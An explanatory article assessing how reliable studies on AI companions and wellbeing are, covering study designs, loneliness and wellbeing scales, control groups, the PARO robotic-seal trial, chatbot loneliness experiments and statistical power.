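# How trustworthy are studies claiming that AI companions improve wellbeing?

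## What the studies claim and how they are built

AI companions are chatbots and robots that people use for friendship, comfort or emotional support rather than to get a task done. Well-known examples are the chatbot services Replika and Character.AI, and PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal. Interest in them has grown alongside public concern about loneliness. The World Health Organization (WHO) has launched a Commission on Social Connection (Li, Geng and colleagues, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, 2026), and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested AI companions as an answer to American loneliness (The Star, *Lonely?*, 2026). In a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% had used an AI companion at least once.

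Many people now claim that these products work. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues titled their 2026 paper *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. *PARO Robot-AIST*, a listing on a conference site of the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine, describes the robot seal as "a proven clinical intervention" for patients with dementia or delirium. The Star claimed the opposite about chatbots, in a headline that said talking to one "will just make you lonelier". Nearly all of these claims are based on questionnaires, and how much the answers can prove depends on how the researchers set up the study.

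### Robots, companion chatbots and therapy chatbots

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people socially. Takanori Shibata, an engineer at the Japanese research institute AIST, began developing animal-like therapy robots in 1993, and his robotic seal PARO went on sale in Japan in 2005, by then in its eighth generation, according to AIST's *PARO Robots* (2019). The robot is 57 centimetres long and weighs 2.7 kilograms, according to Web Japan's *Cuddly Robot Comforts the Elderly*. Bielefeld University's *Paro* explains that it has touch sensors under its fur and sensors for sight, sound and temperature, and that it moves its head, tail and eyes and makes seal noises. It does not talk. Its main users are people with dementia. In the United States it has been a Class II medical device since 2009, the middle of the regulator's three risk classes.

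Robot cats and dogs also combine fur, movement and sound. ElliQ, a robot for older adults, is closer to a chatbot with a body. It talks and reminds people to take their medicine, exercise and contact others, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026).

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, distinguishes companion chatbots from ordinary assistants in three ways: they reply with empathy rather than neutrally, they have no particular task to finish, and their makers build them for long-term bonds. Replika, which launched in 2017 according to *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), gives each user a companion of their own. On Character.AI, people can talk to thousands of characters written by other users, or create their own by specifying a name, a personality and some rules of behaviour. De Freitas puts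 Replika at 2.5 million users, Character.AI at 28 million active users and the Chinese service XiaoIce at over 660 million, but the XiaoIce figure counts everyone who has used it since its launch, so it isn't comparable with the others.

Some people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as companions, Axios reports, though the makers did not design them for this and say that few people use them this way. Such use counts here as AI companionship, because the term covers products that people use for company as well as those sold for that purpose.

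Unlike companions, therapy chatbots like Woebot deliver a structured treatment, usually adapted from an established form of psychotherapy, that aims to reduce the symptoms of a problem such as depression. The distinction is not always clear, since some of the characters on Character.AI are "therapists", but it matters a great deal when interpreting the evidence. Li and colleagues sorted the research by type of system so that good results for therapy chatbots would not be taken as evidence for open-ended companions. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) similarly warns that the studies it cites for possible benefits tested tools with a mental-health purpose, not general-purpose chatbots. A headline that "chatbots help with depression" may therefore be accurate but not apply to Replika.

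### Four common designs

The simplest design is a survey of people who already use a companion. Researchers ask how they use it and how they feel, then look for links between the two. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States, 237 of whom also shared chat histories totaling 464,687 messages. Surveys cover people who use companions in their everyday lives, but a survey conducted only once cannot establish the order of events. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, or something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use.

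In a before-and-after study, participants answer the same questionnaire before and after using the companion for a while. This shows whether their scores changed, but not how they would have changed without the companion. Studies that run for weeks often do little more than this. Pi and Hunter (2026), in *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions*, reviewed 17 studies of change over time and found that most compared a first measurement with a last one, while few tracked how people's behaviour or wellbeing developed in between.

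A randomised controlled trial supplies the missing comparison. Researchers assign people by chance to the companion or to something else, so the groups differ only by luck at the start. If the groups later differ by more than luck can explain, the likely cause is the difference in what they received. Having two groups is not enough without random assignment. In *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction and its impact on loneliness* (2026), Trylińska-Tekielska, Fijałkowski and colleagues let 19 psychology students choose between a chatbot and a psychologist, and students who pick a chatbot may well already differ from students who pick a person.

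The choice between a survey and a trial often depends on the research question rather than the team's skill. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports that one group at the lab has done both a survey of 404 regular companion users and a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users. Overall, though, *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (2026) describes the research on chatbot friends as more subjective and observational than the randomised studies of AI in therapy.

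A meta-analysis collects many studies of the same question and calculates an average effect, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average can only be as good, and as current, as what goes in. For *Efficacy of relational agents for loneliness across age groups*, a team searched 11 databases and included both randomised and non-randomised studies. Their search ended on 16 September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbots in it belong to an earlier generation. Averages can also hide variety. A good meta-analysis therefore reports a prediction interval, the range in which the effect would probably fall in a new setting; Meier et al. (2026) found a wide one for technology-based loneliness programmes, and concluded that effects may differ from place to place. (A scoping review, such as the one by Li and colleagues, is something else. It maps what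 researchers have studied, in their case 58 sources out of 1,280 screened, and does not calculate an average.)

### The questionnaires

Loneliness researchers rely heavily on the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In the version on UCLA's website, people rate statements such as "I lack companionship" and "There is no one I can turn to" from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores for statements that indicate less loneliness, such as "I feel part of a group of friends", before adding up the total. The current Version 3, reproduced in ARIC's *UCLA Loneliness Scale*, turns the statements into questions that begin "How often do you feel…". It has 20 items, so totals range from 20 to 80, with higher totals indicating more loneliness.

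Questions about how often someone feels lonely measure trait loneliness, which is how lonely they are in general. State loneliness is how lonely they feel right now, and a researcher can measure it with a single question before and after a chat. Trait loneliness changes slowly. In Russell's *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996), scores a year apart correlated at 0.73, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else. Someone can stop feeling lonely after a bad evening without any change in their trait loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues mean state loneliness when they write of "momentary feelings of loneliness", in a passage that the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes, but the title of their paper does not make the distinction.

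A three-item short form of the scale asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with those on the full scale in 229 adults aged 50 to 67. Carnegie Mellon University describes it as a measure of loneliness "typically felt", so it too measures loneliness as a trait. The UK's Office for National Statistics recommends using it alongside one direct question about how often people feel lonely.

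The WHO-5 measures wellbeing more broadly. Respondents rate five statements about the past two weeks from 0 to 5, including "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" and "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". The total is multiplied by four to give a score from 0 to 100. WHO (2024) suggests treating a score below 50 as a sign of poor wellbeing and a reason to look further. Topp, Østergaard and colleagues (2015) judged the scale adequate as an outcome measure for clinical trials in their review, *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, although one of the four researchers, Per Bech, had developed it.

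The PHQ-9, the common nine-item form of the PHQ, measures symptoms of depression. People rate how often in the past two weeks they were bothered by problems such as "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless", from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27, and lower is better. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, checked it against interviews by mental-health professionals with 580 patients. Of the patients with major depression, 88% scored 10 or more, and 88% of those without it scored below 10. One suggested threshold for a clinically meaningful improvement is a drop of 5 points, according to *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, a report on a Swedish trial.

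Neither the WHO-5 nor the PHQ-9 includes an item about loneliness or company. A companion could therefore make somebody less lonely without changing either score, or change a score without making them less lonely. Researchers have many other instruments available. In *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship*, Banks and Li (2025) reviewed 71 works and counted more than 50 different measured variables.

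### Reading a result

Studies usually report their results as an effect size, a confidence interval and a p-value. To see what these mean, suppose a team randomly assigns 50 people to a companion chatbot and 50 to no chatbot. After four weeks, the chatbot group averages 58 on the WHO-5 and the other group averages 50. Within each group, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 20 points.

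The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, or 8 / 20 = 0.4. Because d has no units, readers can use it to compare studies that used different questionnaires. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this result is slightly below medium. These labels can mislead, so it helps to convert d back to the original scale, where eight points is two steps on one of the WHO-5's five questions. With d at 0.4, a randomly chosen chatbot user would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

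The confidence interval shows how precisely the trial measured the difference. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so it runs from 0.2 to 15.8 points, a range that includes both almost no effect and a large one. If the team repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference.

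The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap of 8 points or more, in either direction, if the chatbot made no difference. Here it is about 4.6% (p = 0.046), just under the customary threshold of 0.05, so the team would call the result statistically significant. People often misread this as a 4.6% chance that the chatbot has no effect.

A low p-value also doesn't mean the effect is big. With 800 people per group, a gap of 2 points would give the same p-value, but d would be 0.1. With 8 people per group, a gap of 8 points would still give a d of 0.4, but the confidence interval would run from about −12 to 28 and p would be around 0.4.

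### The inference in eight premises

If a trial's chatbot group has a better average score, concluding that "AI companions improve wellbeing" requires eight further premises.

1. **The change would not have happened anyway, and the companion caused it.** People tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and many feel better a month later whatever they do.
2. **It is not chance.** The interval in the invented trial came within a fifth of a point of zero.
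3. **The score stands for wellbeing.** Somebody can feel less left out tonight and still have a life that is going badly.
4. **The answers reflect feelings and not the study's cues.** Participants can often guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will oblige.
5. **The benefit lasts.** A new gadget can be cheering simply because it is new.
6. **It holds for the people who use these products.** What is true of psychology students may not be true of a nursing-home resident with dementia.
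7. **The researchers reported the full record.** A team that gives out ten questionnaires and publishes the two that improved has misled its readers, even if every number it printed is correct.
8. **Other teams find it too.** Any single study can go wrong in ways that its own authors cannot see.

Each premise is modest, but the inference needs all of them. If each had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be only 43%. They are not really independent (selective reporting, for example, also makes chance findings look solid), so the figure is only a rough guide to how quickly small doubts add up.

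When a premise fails, the study supports the claim less strongly or supports a more limited claim. If the benefit fades after a week but every other premise holds, the companion still improved people's wellbeing for that week. If there was no comparison group, nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot, but it may still have helped. A failed premise is not evidence that companions do nothing, let alone that they do harm. The claim that chatbots make people lonelier needs the same eight premises, applied to harm instead of benefit.

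## What the companion is compared with

The first premise is that the companion caused an improvement that would not have happened anyway. How well a study supports this depends on what the comparison group did. Outperforming 15 minutes of sitting alone is an easier test for a chatbot than outperforming a chat with another person.

### Why scores fall on their own

Loneliness scores often improve without any intervention. One reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to average the next time. An answer on a given day reflects both how lonely someone usually is and what kind of week they are having. If researchers recruit only people with high scores, they will get some who are usually lonely and some who answered after a breakup or an empty weekend. A month later, many of those who were having a bad week will score lower, and the group's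 average will drop.

The size of the drop depends on how far the recruits are from the average and on how closely two sets of scores correlate (r). If the population's average and spread stay the same,

expected fall = (1 − r) × (recruits' average − population average).

Suppose the population averages 40 on the 20-item UCLA scale, with a standard deviation of 10, and a team recruits people who average 60. Given the one-year test-retest correlation of 0.73 that Russell found, the recruits' average would fall by (1 − 0.73) × 20 = 5.4 points in a year without any intervention. A before-and-after study could report this as a medium-sized benefit (d = 0.54). State loneliness changes faster, so its correlation over the same period should be lower and the fall larger, for example 10 points at a correlation of 0.5.

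Studies that don't screen for loneliness can have the same problem, because people may download a companion app, or volunteer for a study of one, when they feel unusually bad. Regression to the mean can also make a product seem to help the loneliest people most. According to a report on a 2025 seminar about *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, lonelier participants benefited more. That may be true, but people with very high loneliness scores before a chat would tend to show larger falls even if the chat did nothing, and scores that start near zero can barely fall. A fair test would compare the loneliest chatbot users with equally lonely people in the comparison group.

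Scores can also improve over time without a companion, as new students make friends or grief eases. But dementia gets worse over time, so a steady score over ten weeks in a nursing home might be a real benefit, which researchers would miss without a comparison group.

Answering the same questions repeatedly can change the answers. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, one group only rated their loneliness once a day, and their scores still fell by an average of 1.42 points a day on a 100-point scale. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. They may also have become bored with the questions, or rated themselves more harshly the first time. In an article also called *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen put the total fall at 17 points with the chatbot and 10 without it.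 His 17-point figure seems to cover the period from before the first chat to after the last one. Without a comparison group, the whole 17-point fall would have been attributed to the chatbot.

### What each comparison group removes

It helps to think of a measured improvement as a sum:

improvement = regression to the mean + passing time + repeated questioning + attention from others + a pleasant activity + the companion itself

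Attention here means attention from people, such as a research assistant who visits three times a week. The pleasant activity part is the benefit of spending the same 15 minutes in any agreeable way. The last part is what only the companion provides, such as a robot's reaction to being stroked or a chatbot's sympathetic replies. If a comparison group also gets some of these parts, subtracting its change in wellbeing from the companion group's removes their effect.

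| Comparison group | What the subtraction removes | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | All six parts |
| No activity, usual care or a waitlist | Regression to the mean, passing time and (if both groups answer equally often) repeated questioning | Attention, the pleasant activity and the companion |
| Active control | The above, plus attention and much of the pleasant activity | What the companion adds to that particular activity |
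| Inert look-alike | The above, plus everything about the object except the missing feature | The effect of that feature |
| Human partner | The above, plus the benefit of company in general | The gap between the machine and a person |

The parts will not add up this neatly. Attention may help a lonely person more than a sociable one, for example, and participants' expectations can affect several parts at once. Still, the sum shows what a given trial can and can't establish.

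Studies often compare using a companion with using nothing. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a French trial of 12,365 adults that compared four weeks of personal conversations with chatbots with ordinary days, and found that the chatbot group became lonelier. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students with a wellness companion did better than students without the app. Neither trial can separate the harm or benefit of the chatbot itself from the effect of the time and effort spent using it. Waitlist comparisons can also make the product look better than it is, because people who expect to receive it soon may put off looking for other help.

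An active control helps rule out more alternative explanations. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), for example, gave their comparison group word games in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. If a study compares a chatbot with a human partner and finds no difference, both may have helped, or neither. Researchers therefore also need a third group, such as the students who wrote a one-sentence daily journal in the trial described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

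The right comparison depends on the decision. For someone who would otherwise spend the evening doing nothing, a comparison with nothing is informative, and it hardly matters whether the benefit comes from the chatbot's sympathy or just from having something to do. A care home choosing between a robotic seal and a soft toy needs to know what the robotics add, and anyone who claims that the AI is responsible for a benefit needs the same kind of comparison.

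### A robotic seal and the same seal switched off

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports what was then the largest trial of PARO, with 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities in Queensland, Australia. The researchers randomised whole facilities rather than individual residents, because residents living together might have handled each other's seals. Nine facilities (138 residents) received PARO, ten (140) received a plush toy and nine (137) received usual care. The toy was a PARO with its robotic features disabled, so it had the same fur, shape and face.

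A research assistant gave each resident either PARO, the robotic seal, or the toy three afternoons a week for ten weeks, using the same scripted introduction, then left and came back 15 minutes later. In earlier PARO studies, a person had stayed to encourage interaction, which made it hard to tell whether residents were responding to the robot or the person. Here both groups got the same brief visits and something soft to hold, and they attended a similar number of sessions, averaging 25.8 out of 30 for PARO and 24.1 for the toy. Any difference between these groups should therefore come from the robotics, while the difference between PARO and usual care also includes the effects of the visits and the soft object.

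The assistants filmed each resident for 15 minutes before a session and 15 minutes during it. In the usual-care group, they filmed an ordinary half-hour in the afternoon. Coders then measured how long the resident showed signs of pleasure, agitation and other states. Staff also rated 14 kinds of agitated behaviour over the previous two weeks, giving a total score between 14 and 70. The table gives the adjusted differences between groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

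| Measure | PARO minus usual care | Toy minus usual care | PARO minus toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the object | – | – | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05) |
| Talking to or about it | – | – | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40) |
| Pleasure | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94) | 0.32 (−0.45 to 1.10) | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) |
| Neutral expression | −3.09 (−5.72 to −0.45) | −3.58 (−5.91 to −1.26) | 0.50 (−1.86 to 2.86) |
| Reduction in agitation, on video | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) |
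| Agitation, rated by staff | −1.89 (−5.81 to 2.02) | −0.90 (−5.92 to 4.11) | −0.99 (−5.76 to 3.78) |

PARO did better than usual care on pleasure, neutral expression and agitation seen on video, but the effects were small (d between 0.12 and 0.20). It did better than the toy, a seal that didn't move, only on engagement. Residents looked at the moving seal a good deal more than at the still one (d = 0.61) and talked somewhat more (d = 0.29). They did not clearly touch or handle it more, or use it more to engage with other people.

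The first column of the table is, apart from rounding, the sum of the other two, so the estimates show how much of PARO's advantage over usual care came with the toy and how much came with the robotics. The toy accounts for 2.05 of the 3.33 points for filmed agitation and for the whole effect on neutral expression, while the robotics account for 0.79 of the 1.12 points for pleasure. None of the robotic contributions to mood or agitation is clearly different from zero, but the intervals are wide enough that some of them could be real, so the trial does not establish that the toy works as well as PARO. Much of what PARO appears to do for agitation may come from the visit and from having something soft to hold, and whether the robotics improve mood remains uncertain.

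The evidence that the robotics add pleasure is strongest in the first week, when PARO led the toy by 5.51 points (d = 0.59). The lead shrank to 1.62 points in week 5 and 1.20 in week 10, neither of which was statistically significant. Residents with PARO also showed more anger than the usual-care group in weeks 1 and 5. After reviewing the videos, Moyle and colleagues attributed this to a few residents who were angry about things such as having an activity interrupted or the seal taken away, but they accept that it may be an adverse effect.

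The staff ratings showed no significant difference between any of the groups. The two measures of agitation need not contradict each other, since a resident might be calmer with the seal in their lap but no calmer for the rest of the week. But the staff ratings are weak evidence of no effect. Many staff never completed them, and the published average changes cover only 209 of the 415 residents. The team filled gaps with each resident's last rating, which assumes that nothing changed and can hide a difference. Among the 209, agitation at week 10 had fallen by 2.66 points with PARO and 1.68 with the toy, and risen by 1.22 with usual care. A PARO study with no comparison group would have reported the 2.66-point fall as a success.

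Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be an effective choice where resources are limited, and that PARO should not replace time with staff.

### A chatbot against a person, YouTube or nothing

An inactive look-alike is harder to make for a chatbot, because a chatbot that doesn't reply barely resembles one that does. De Freitas and colleagues approached the problem by using several comparisons in four preregistered experiments on AI companions they had built. The details below come from the 2024 working paper version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In all four experiments, participants from online panels used 100-point scales to rate how lonely they felt at that moment. The team did not select people for being lonely, so regression to the mean should have had little effect on the averages.

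The first experiment, in April 2023, had five groups. For 15 minutes, people chatted with an AI companion, chatted with the same AI posing as a human, chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone without a device. Each group's average loneliness changed as follows.

| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 |
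| AI posing as a human | 32 | 42.70 | 32.83 | −9.87 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 |

The team concluded from these figures that the companion reduced loneliness "on par only with interacting with another person", and more than YouTube did. However, the tests behind that conclusion only compare loneliness before and after within each group. The fall was statistically significant for the companion (p < 0.001) and just missed significance for YouTube (p = 0.064), but that doesn't establish that the two falls differ. The companion's fall was 3.69 points larger, and a 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the published averages and t-statistics, runs from about −1 to 8 points. The data are therefore compatible with the companion having no advantage over YouTube.

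The same calculation weakens the claim that the chatbot did as well as a human. The two falls were almost identical, but the interval for the difference runs from about 7 points in the human's favour to 6 in the chatbot's, so either could have been better by about as much as the effect itself. The human was also a stranger from the same online panel who typed for 15 minutes and had not been told to be kind, whereas the chatbot's makers had told it to be creative, interesting and very talkative. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the companion compares with a friend.

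The companion clearly beat doing nothing, by 11.67 points. But more than 40% of that gap arose because the people doing nothing became lonelier. They had to stay alone with their thoughts, with no phone, person or pet, which isn't how most people would otherwise spend 15 minutes.

Some of the groups were also no longer random once the experiment began. Participants in the human group who could not find a partner within a minute moved to the group with the disguised AI. The team then analysed only the 37% of the disguised-AI group who believed they were talking to a person, who may have been the ones whose conversations went best. This makes it risky to draw conclusions from the large fall in that group, though Nielsen took it as a hint that AI companions might outperform humans if people didn't know they were talking to an AI.

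A further 305 of the original 601 participants were excluded for failing a comprehension check, most of them on a confusing question about the order of the questions they had answered. De Freitas and colleagues report that when they repeated their analyses with these people included, all the results stayed significant and in the same direction. That is reassuring about the exclusions, but the tests still compare participants before and after rather than comparing groups.

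### A week of chatting against a daily survey

The second experiment, in April 2024, had the survey-only group. One group chatted with a companion for 15 minutes every day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. The survey-only group rated theirs once a day, and a third group only predicted how they would feel. The companion now ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. The analysis covered the 314 people in the chatbot group and the 362 in the survey-only group who completed all seven days.

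Across the week, loneliness averaged 36.64 before a chat and 30.74 after it, a fall of 5.90 points (d = 0.20). After-chat scores were also 5.46 points lower than the survey-only group's in the team's model, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days. So people felt somewhat less lonely just after chatting than the survey-only group felt at whatever time they filled in their survey.

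That comparison is uneven because a day's participation took about 20 minutes in the chatbot group and 1.4 minutes in the survey-only group. The 5.46 points therefore include any effect that another pleasant 15-minute activity would have had. The chatbot group also answered right after its treatment, while the survey-only group had no treatment. If a pleasant chat makes everyone a bit less lonely for half an hour before they return to normal, this design will show a difference every day.

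The scores from before each chat are more useful for judging whether the benefit lasted, because from the second day onwards they show how people felt roughly a day after their last conversation. If the benefit lasted, these scores should be lower than the survey-only group's.

A rough comparison suggests that people who chatted every day were about as lonely before their next chat as people who never chatted. The before-chat average was 36.64, and adding the 5.46-point gap to the after-chat average puts the survey-only group's average at about 36. The comparison is rough because the before-chat average includes the first day, when nobody had chatted yet, and the groups may have started at slightly different levels.

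The trends over the week avoid that problem, and they point the same way. Loneliness scores fell by 1.42 points a day in the survey-only group. In the chatbot group, the after-chat scores fell by 0.92 a day, and the same model implies that the before-chat scores fell by about 1.35. (A second model in the working paper implies that the after-chat scores also fell by 1.35, with no significant difference from the survey-only group.) Loneliness did not fall faster with the chatbot by any of these estimates. A more exact test would compare the before-chat scores on days two to seven with the survey-only group's scores, adjusting for the first day. Other researchers can run this test, because the team has put its data and code on GitHub.

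De Freitas has since reached much the same conclusion. In a 2026 review of the field, he notes that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions" and describes them as acute rather than durable relief. In the 2024 abstract of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the companion reduces loneliness "over the course of a week", while the 2026 version in the *Journal of Consumer Research* refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". Even an hour of relief may be worth having if it returns every day.

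De Freitas was less careful in his article for the newspaper To Vima, *Can AI make us less lonely?*, where he wrote that companion users' loneliness fell by 16 percentage points over the week. The figure matches the average drop within a single session, from 36.64 to 30.74. That is 16 *percent* of the starting score but only about 6 points on the scale. The article similarly reports the 7-point drop in the first experiment as "20 percentage points".

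More people dropped out of the chatbot group than the survey-only group (23% against 14%). If those who left were the ones who disliked the companion, the remaining scores would make it look more effective than it was. De Freitas and colleagues matched people in the two groups on demographics, and separately repeated the analysis with the dropouts included. Both checks gave similar results. The second is more persuasive, because matching on age or sex can't correct for how much people liked the chatbot. The researchers also argue that unequal dropout can't distort the fall in scores from before to after a chat, because each person is compared with themselves. That is true for the people who stayed, but those who left might have shown smaller falls.

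### A warm chatbot against a cold one

The third experiment has a much better comparison. In May 2024, 1,381 people spent 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The first was Jessie, the caring companion from the week-long experiment. The second was a general assistant told to be formal and precise and to avoid personal interaction. The third would help only with basic grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

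Loneliness fell by 8.73 points with the companion and 2.10 with the assistant, and rose by 0.51 with the restricted bot. This time the team compared the changes between groups. The change with the companion was 9.24 points better than with the restricted bot (d = 0.50) and 6.63 points better than with the assistant (d = 0.38), and both differences are far too large to attribute to chance. Everyone had typed to the same language model for the same length of time and answered the same questions twice, so regression to the mean, the passage of time and repeated questioning can't explain these differences.

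The restricted bot is the closest equivalent in these experiments to a seal with its robotics off, but it differs from the companion in more than warmth. Fifteen minutes with software that refuses nearly every request is tedious, and a bad comparison group can make almost anything look good. The scores only weakly support this concern. If the restricted bot had made people feel worse, their loneliness should have risen by more than half a point. The comparison still cannot separate the companion's effect from the benefit of any enjoyable activity, because the restricted bot did not offer one.

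The assistant was more useful to talk to, but it was colder than the assistants people actually use. It had formal instructions and no human name, and it displayed "Processing your request, please wait" where the companion displayed "Jessie is writing". The experiment is therefore good evidence that a friendly manner matters in a single session, but weaker evidence that a dedicated companion app beats ChatGPT, which can be friendly too.

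De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the difference to feeling heard. On a 100-point scale, people gave the companion 70.63 for items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", against 24.85 for the assistant and 11.51 for the restricted bot. In a statistical analysis, these ratings were more strongly linked to the fall in loneliness than ratings of the chatbot's performance were. The explanation is plausible, but the team randomised only which chatbot each person used. People rated the chatbot after the chat, so someone who had enjoyed the conversation might have felt less lonely and rated the bot as more understanding for that reason alone.

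In the last experiment, the team didn't ask about loneliness before the chat. Such questions can make people think about being lonely, and a cheerful conversation might then only relieve a feeling the questions had caused. Among 713 people, loneliness after the chat averaged 25.62 with the companion and 36.91 with the restricted bot, a gap of 11.29 points (d = 0.40). Because people were assigned at random, the two groups can be compared without a first measurement. The result rules out the earlier questions as the source of the benefit. It also offers some further reassurance that the restricted bot didn't make people lonelier, because 36.91 is close to the pre-chat averages of 36 to 37 in the previous two experiments.

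The remaining objection is that writing about yourself, or being distracted for a while, might work just as well. The journal version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* concludes that neither self-disclosure nor distraction alone explains the effect. According to De Freitas, the companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or YouTube did. Journaling is a fairer comparison than the restricted bot because it lets people express their feelings without anyone answering. But it doesn't show how the companion would compare with something people choose because they enjoy it, such as a walk or a favourite programme, or with a call to someone they know.

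## How many people were studied

Even a fair comparison is weak evidence if the groups are too small. With 15 people per group, two or three residents who happen to have a good month can create a difference or hide one. The number of participants therefore matters a great deal, both for the second premise, that the result is not chance, and for interpreting a study that found no effect.

### How many people a trial needs

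Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of that size.

A rule of thumb for two equal groups of n people follows from three facts. The standard error of d is about √(2/n). A result is significant at the usual threshold when the observed d is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. And because of chance, the observed d varies around the true one, but 80% of the time it falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero:

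d = 2.80 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

A trial needs about 63 people per group to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5), about 390 for a small one (0.2), and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) used a more exact method in *Have I Got the Power?* and got 64 per group for a medium effect. They found that with only 30 per group, power drops to a little under 50%, so the trial is about as likely to miss the effect as to find it.

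### The usual size of a robot study

Most studies of how people respond to robots are much smaller than this. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) covered 84 studies with a median of 36 participants. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022) collected figures from nine meta-analyses, four of which gave medians between 21 and 37. The trials of robot pets in care homes listed by Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019) in *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* had a median of 60 participants. The last column of the table applies the rule of thumb as if every study had split its participants into two equal groups.

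| Subject of the studies | Number of studies | Median participants | Smallest d detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and robots | 84 | 36 | 0.9 |
| Personal space around robots | 27 | 37 | 0.9 |
| Children's trust in robots | 20 | 29 | 1.0 |
| Robot design at work | 81 | 22 | 1.2 |
| Reactions to human-like robots | 49 | 21 | 1.2 |
| Robot pets in care homes | 9 | 60 | 0.7 |

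The last column understates the sensitivity of studies in which each person tried every version of the robot, because those need fewer people, and overstates it for studies with three or more groups. Only the last row is about wellbeing in the relevant sense, and its trials are larger than the rest. But a typical trial of a robot pet could reliably detect only an effect well above medium, and the largest trial found effects of 0.2 or less on mood and agitation.

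Averages make the typical study look larger than it is, because a few big studies pull them up. The personality review had a mean of 60 participants but a median of 36. *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020) reports a mean of 44.7 for studies of healthcare robots. The number of people in each group matters most, and most experimental conditions had fewer than 20 in the 101 conference papers from 2013 to 2015 that Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues examined in *From Characterising Three Years of HRI to Methodology and Reporting Recommendations*.

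Few of these researchers seem to have worked out how many people they needed. Bartlett and colleagues checked 68 experiments from two robotics conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that five reported a power analysis. Two of those five calculated power only after the study was over, when it was too late to recruit more people. Most of the robot pet trials that Abbott and colleagues reviewed did include a power calculation.

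Chatbot researchers can recruit online, so their trials are often much larger. De Freitas and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with two colder ones, with about 460 people per group, enough to detect a d of about 0.18. In very large trials, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. If the French trial of 12,365 adults had divided them into two equal groups, it could have detected a d of 0.05. In a trial of that size, how much lonelier the chatbot users became matters far more than whether the difference was significant.

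### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power obviously leads researchers to miss real effects. Less obviously, it makes the effects they do find look too big.

Suppose a robot has a true effect of d = 0.2, and many teams each test it on 36 people in two equal groups. The standard error is √(2/18) = 0.33, so a team needs an observed d of at least 1.96 × 0.33 = 0.65 to reach significance. Any significant result in the robot's favour will therefore overstate its effect more than threefold. About 9% of the teams will get one, and their estimates will average about 0.8, four times the true effect. With 390 people per group, the significant results would average about 0.23.

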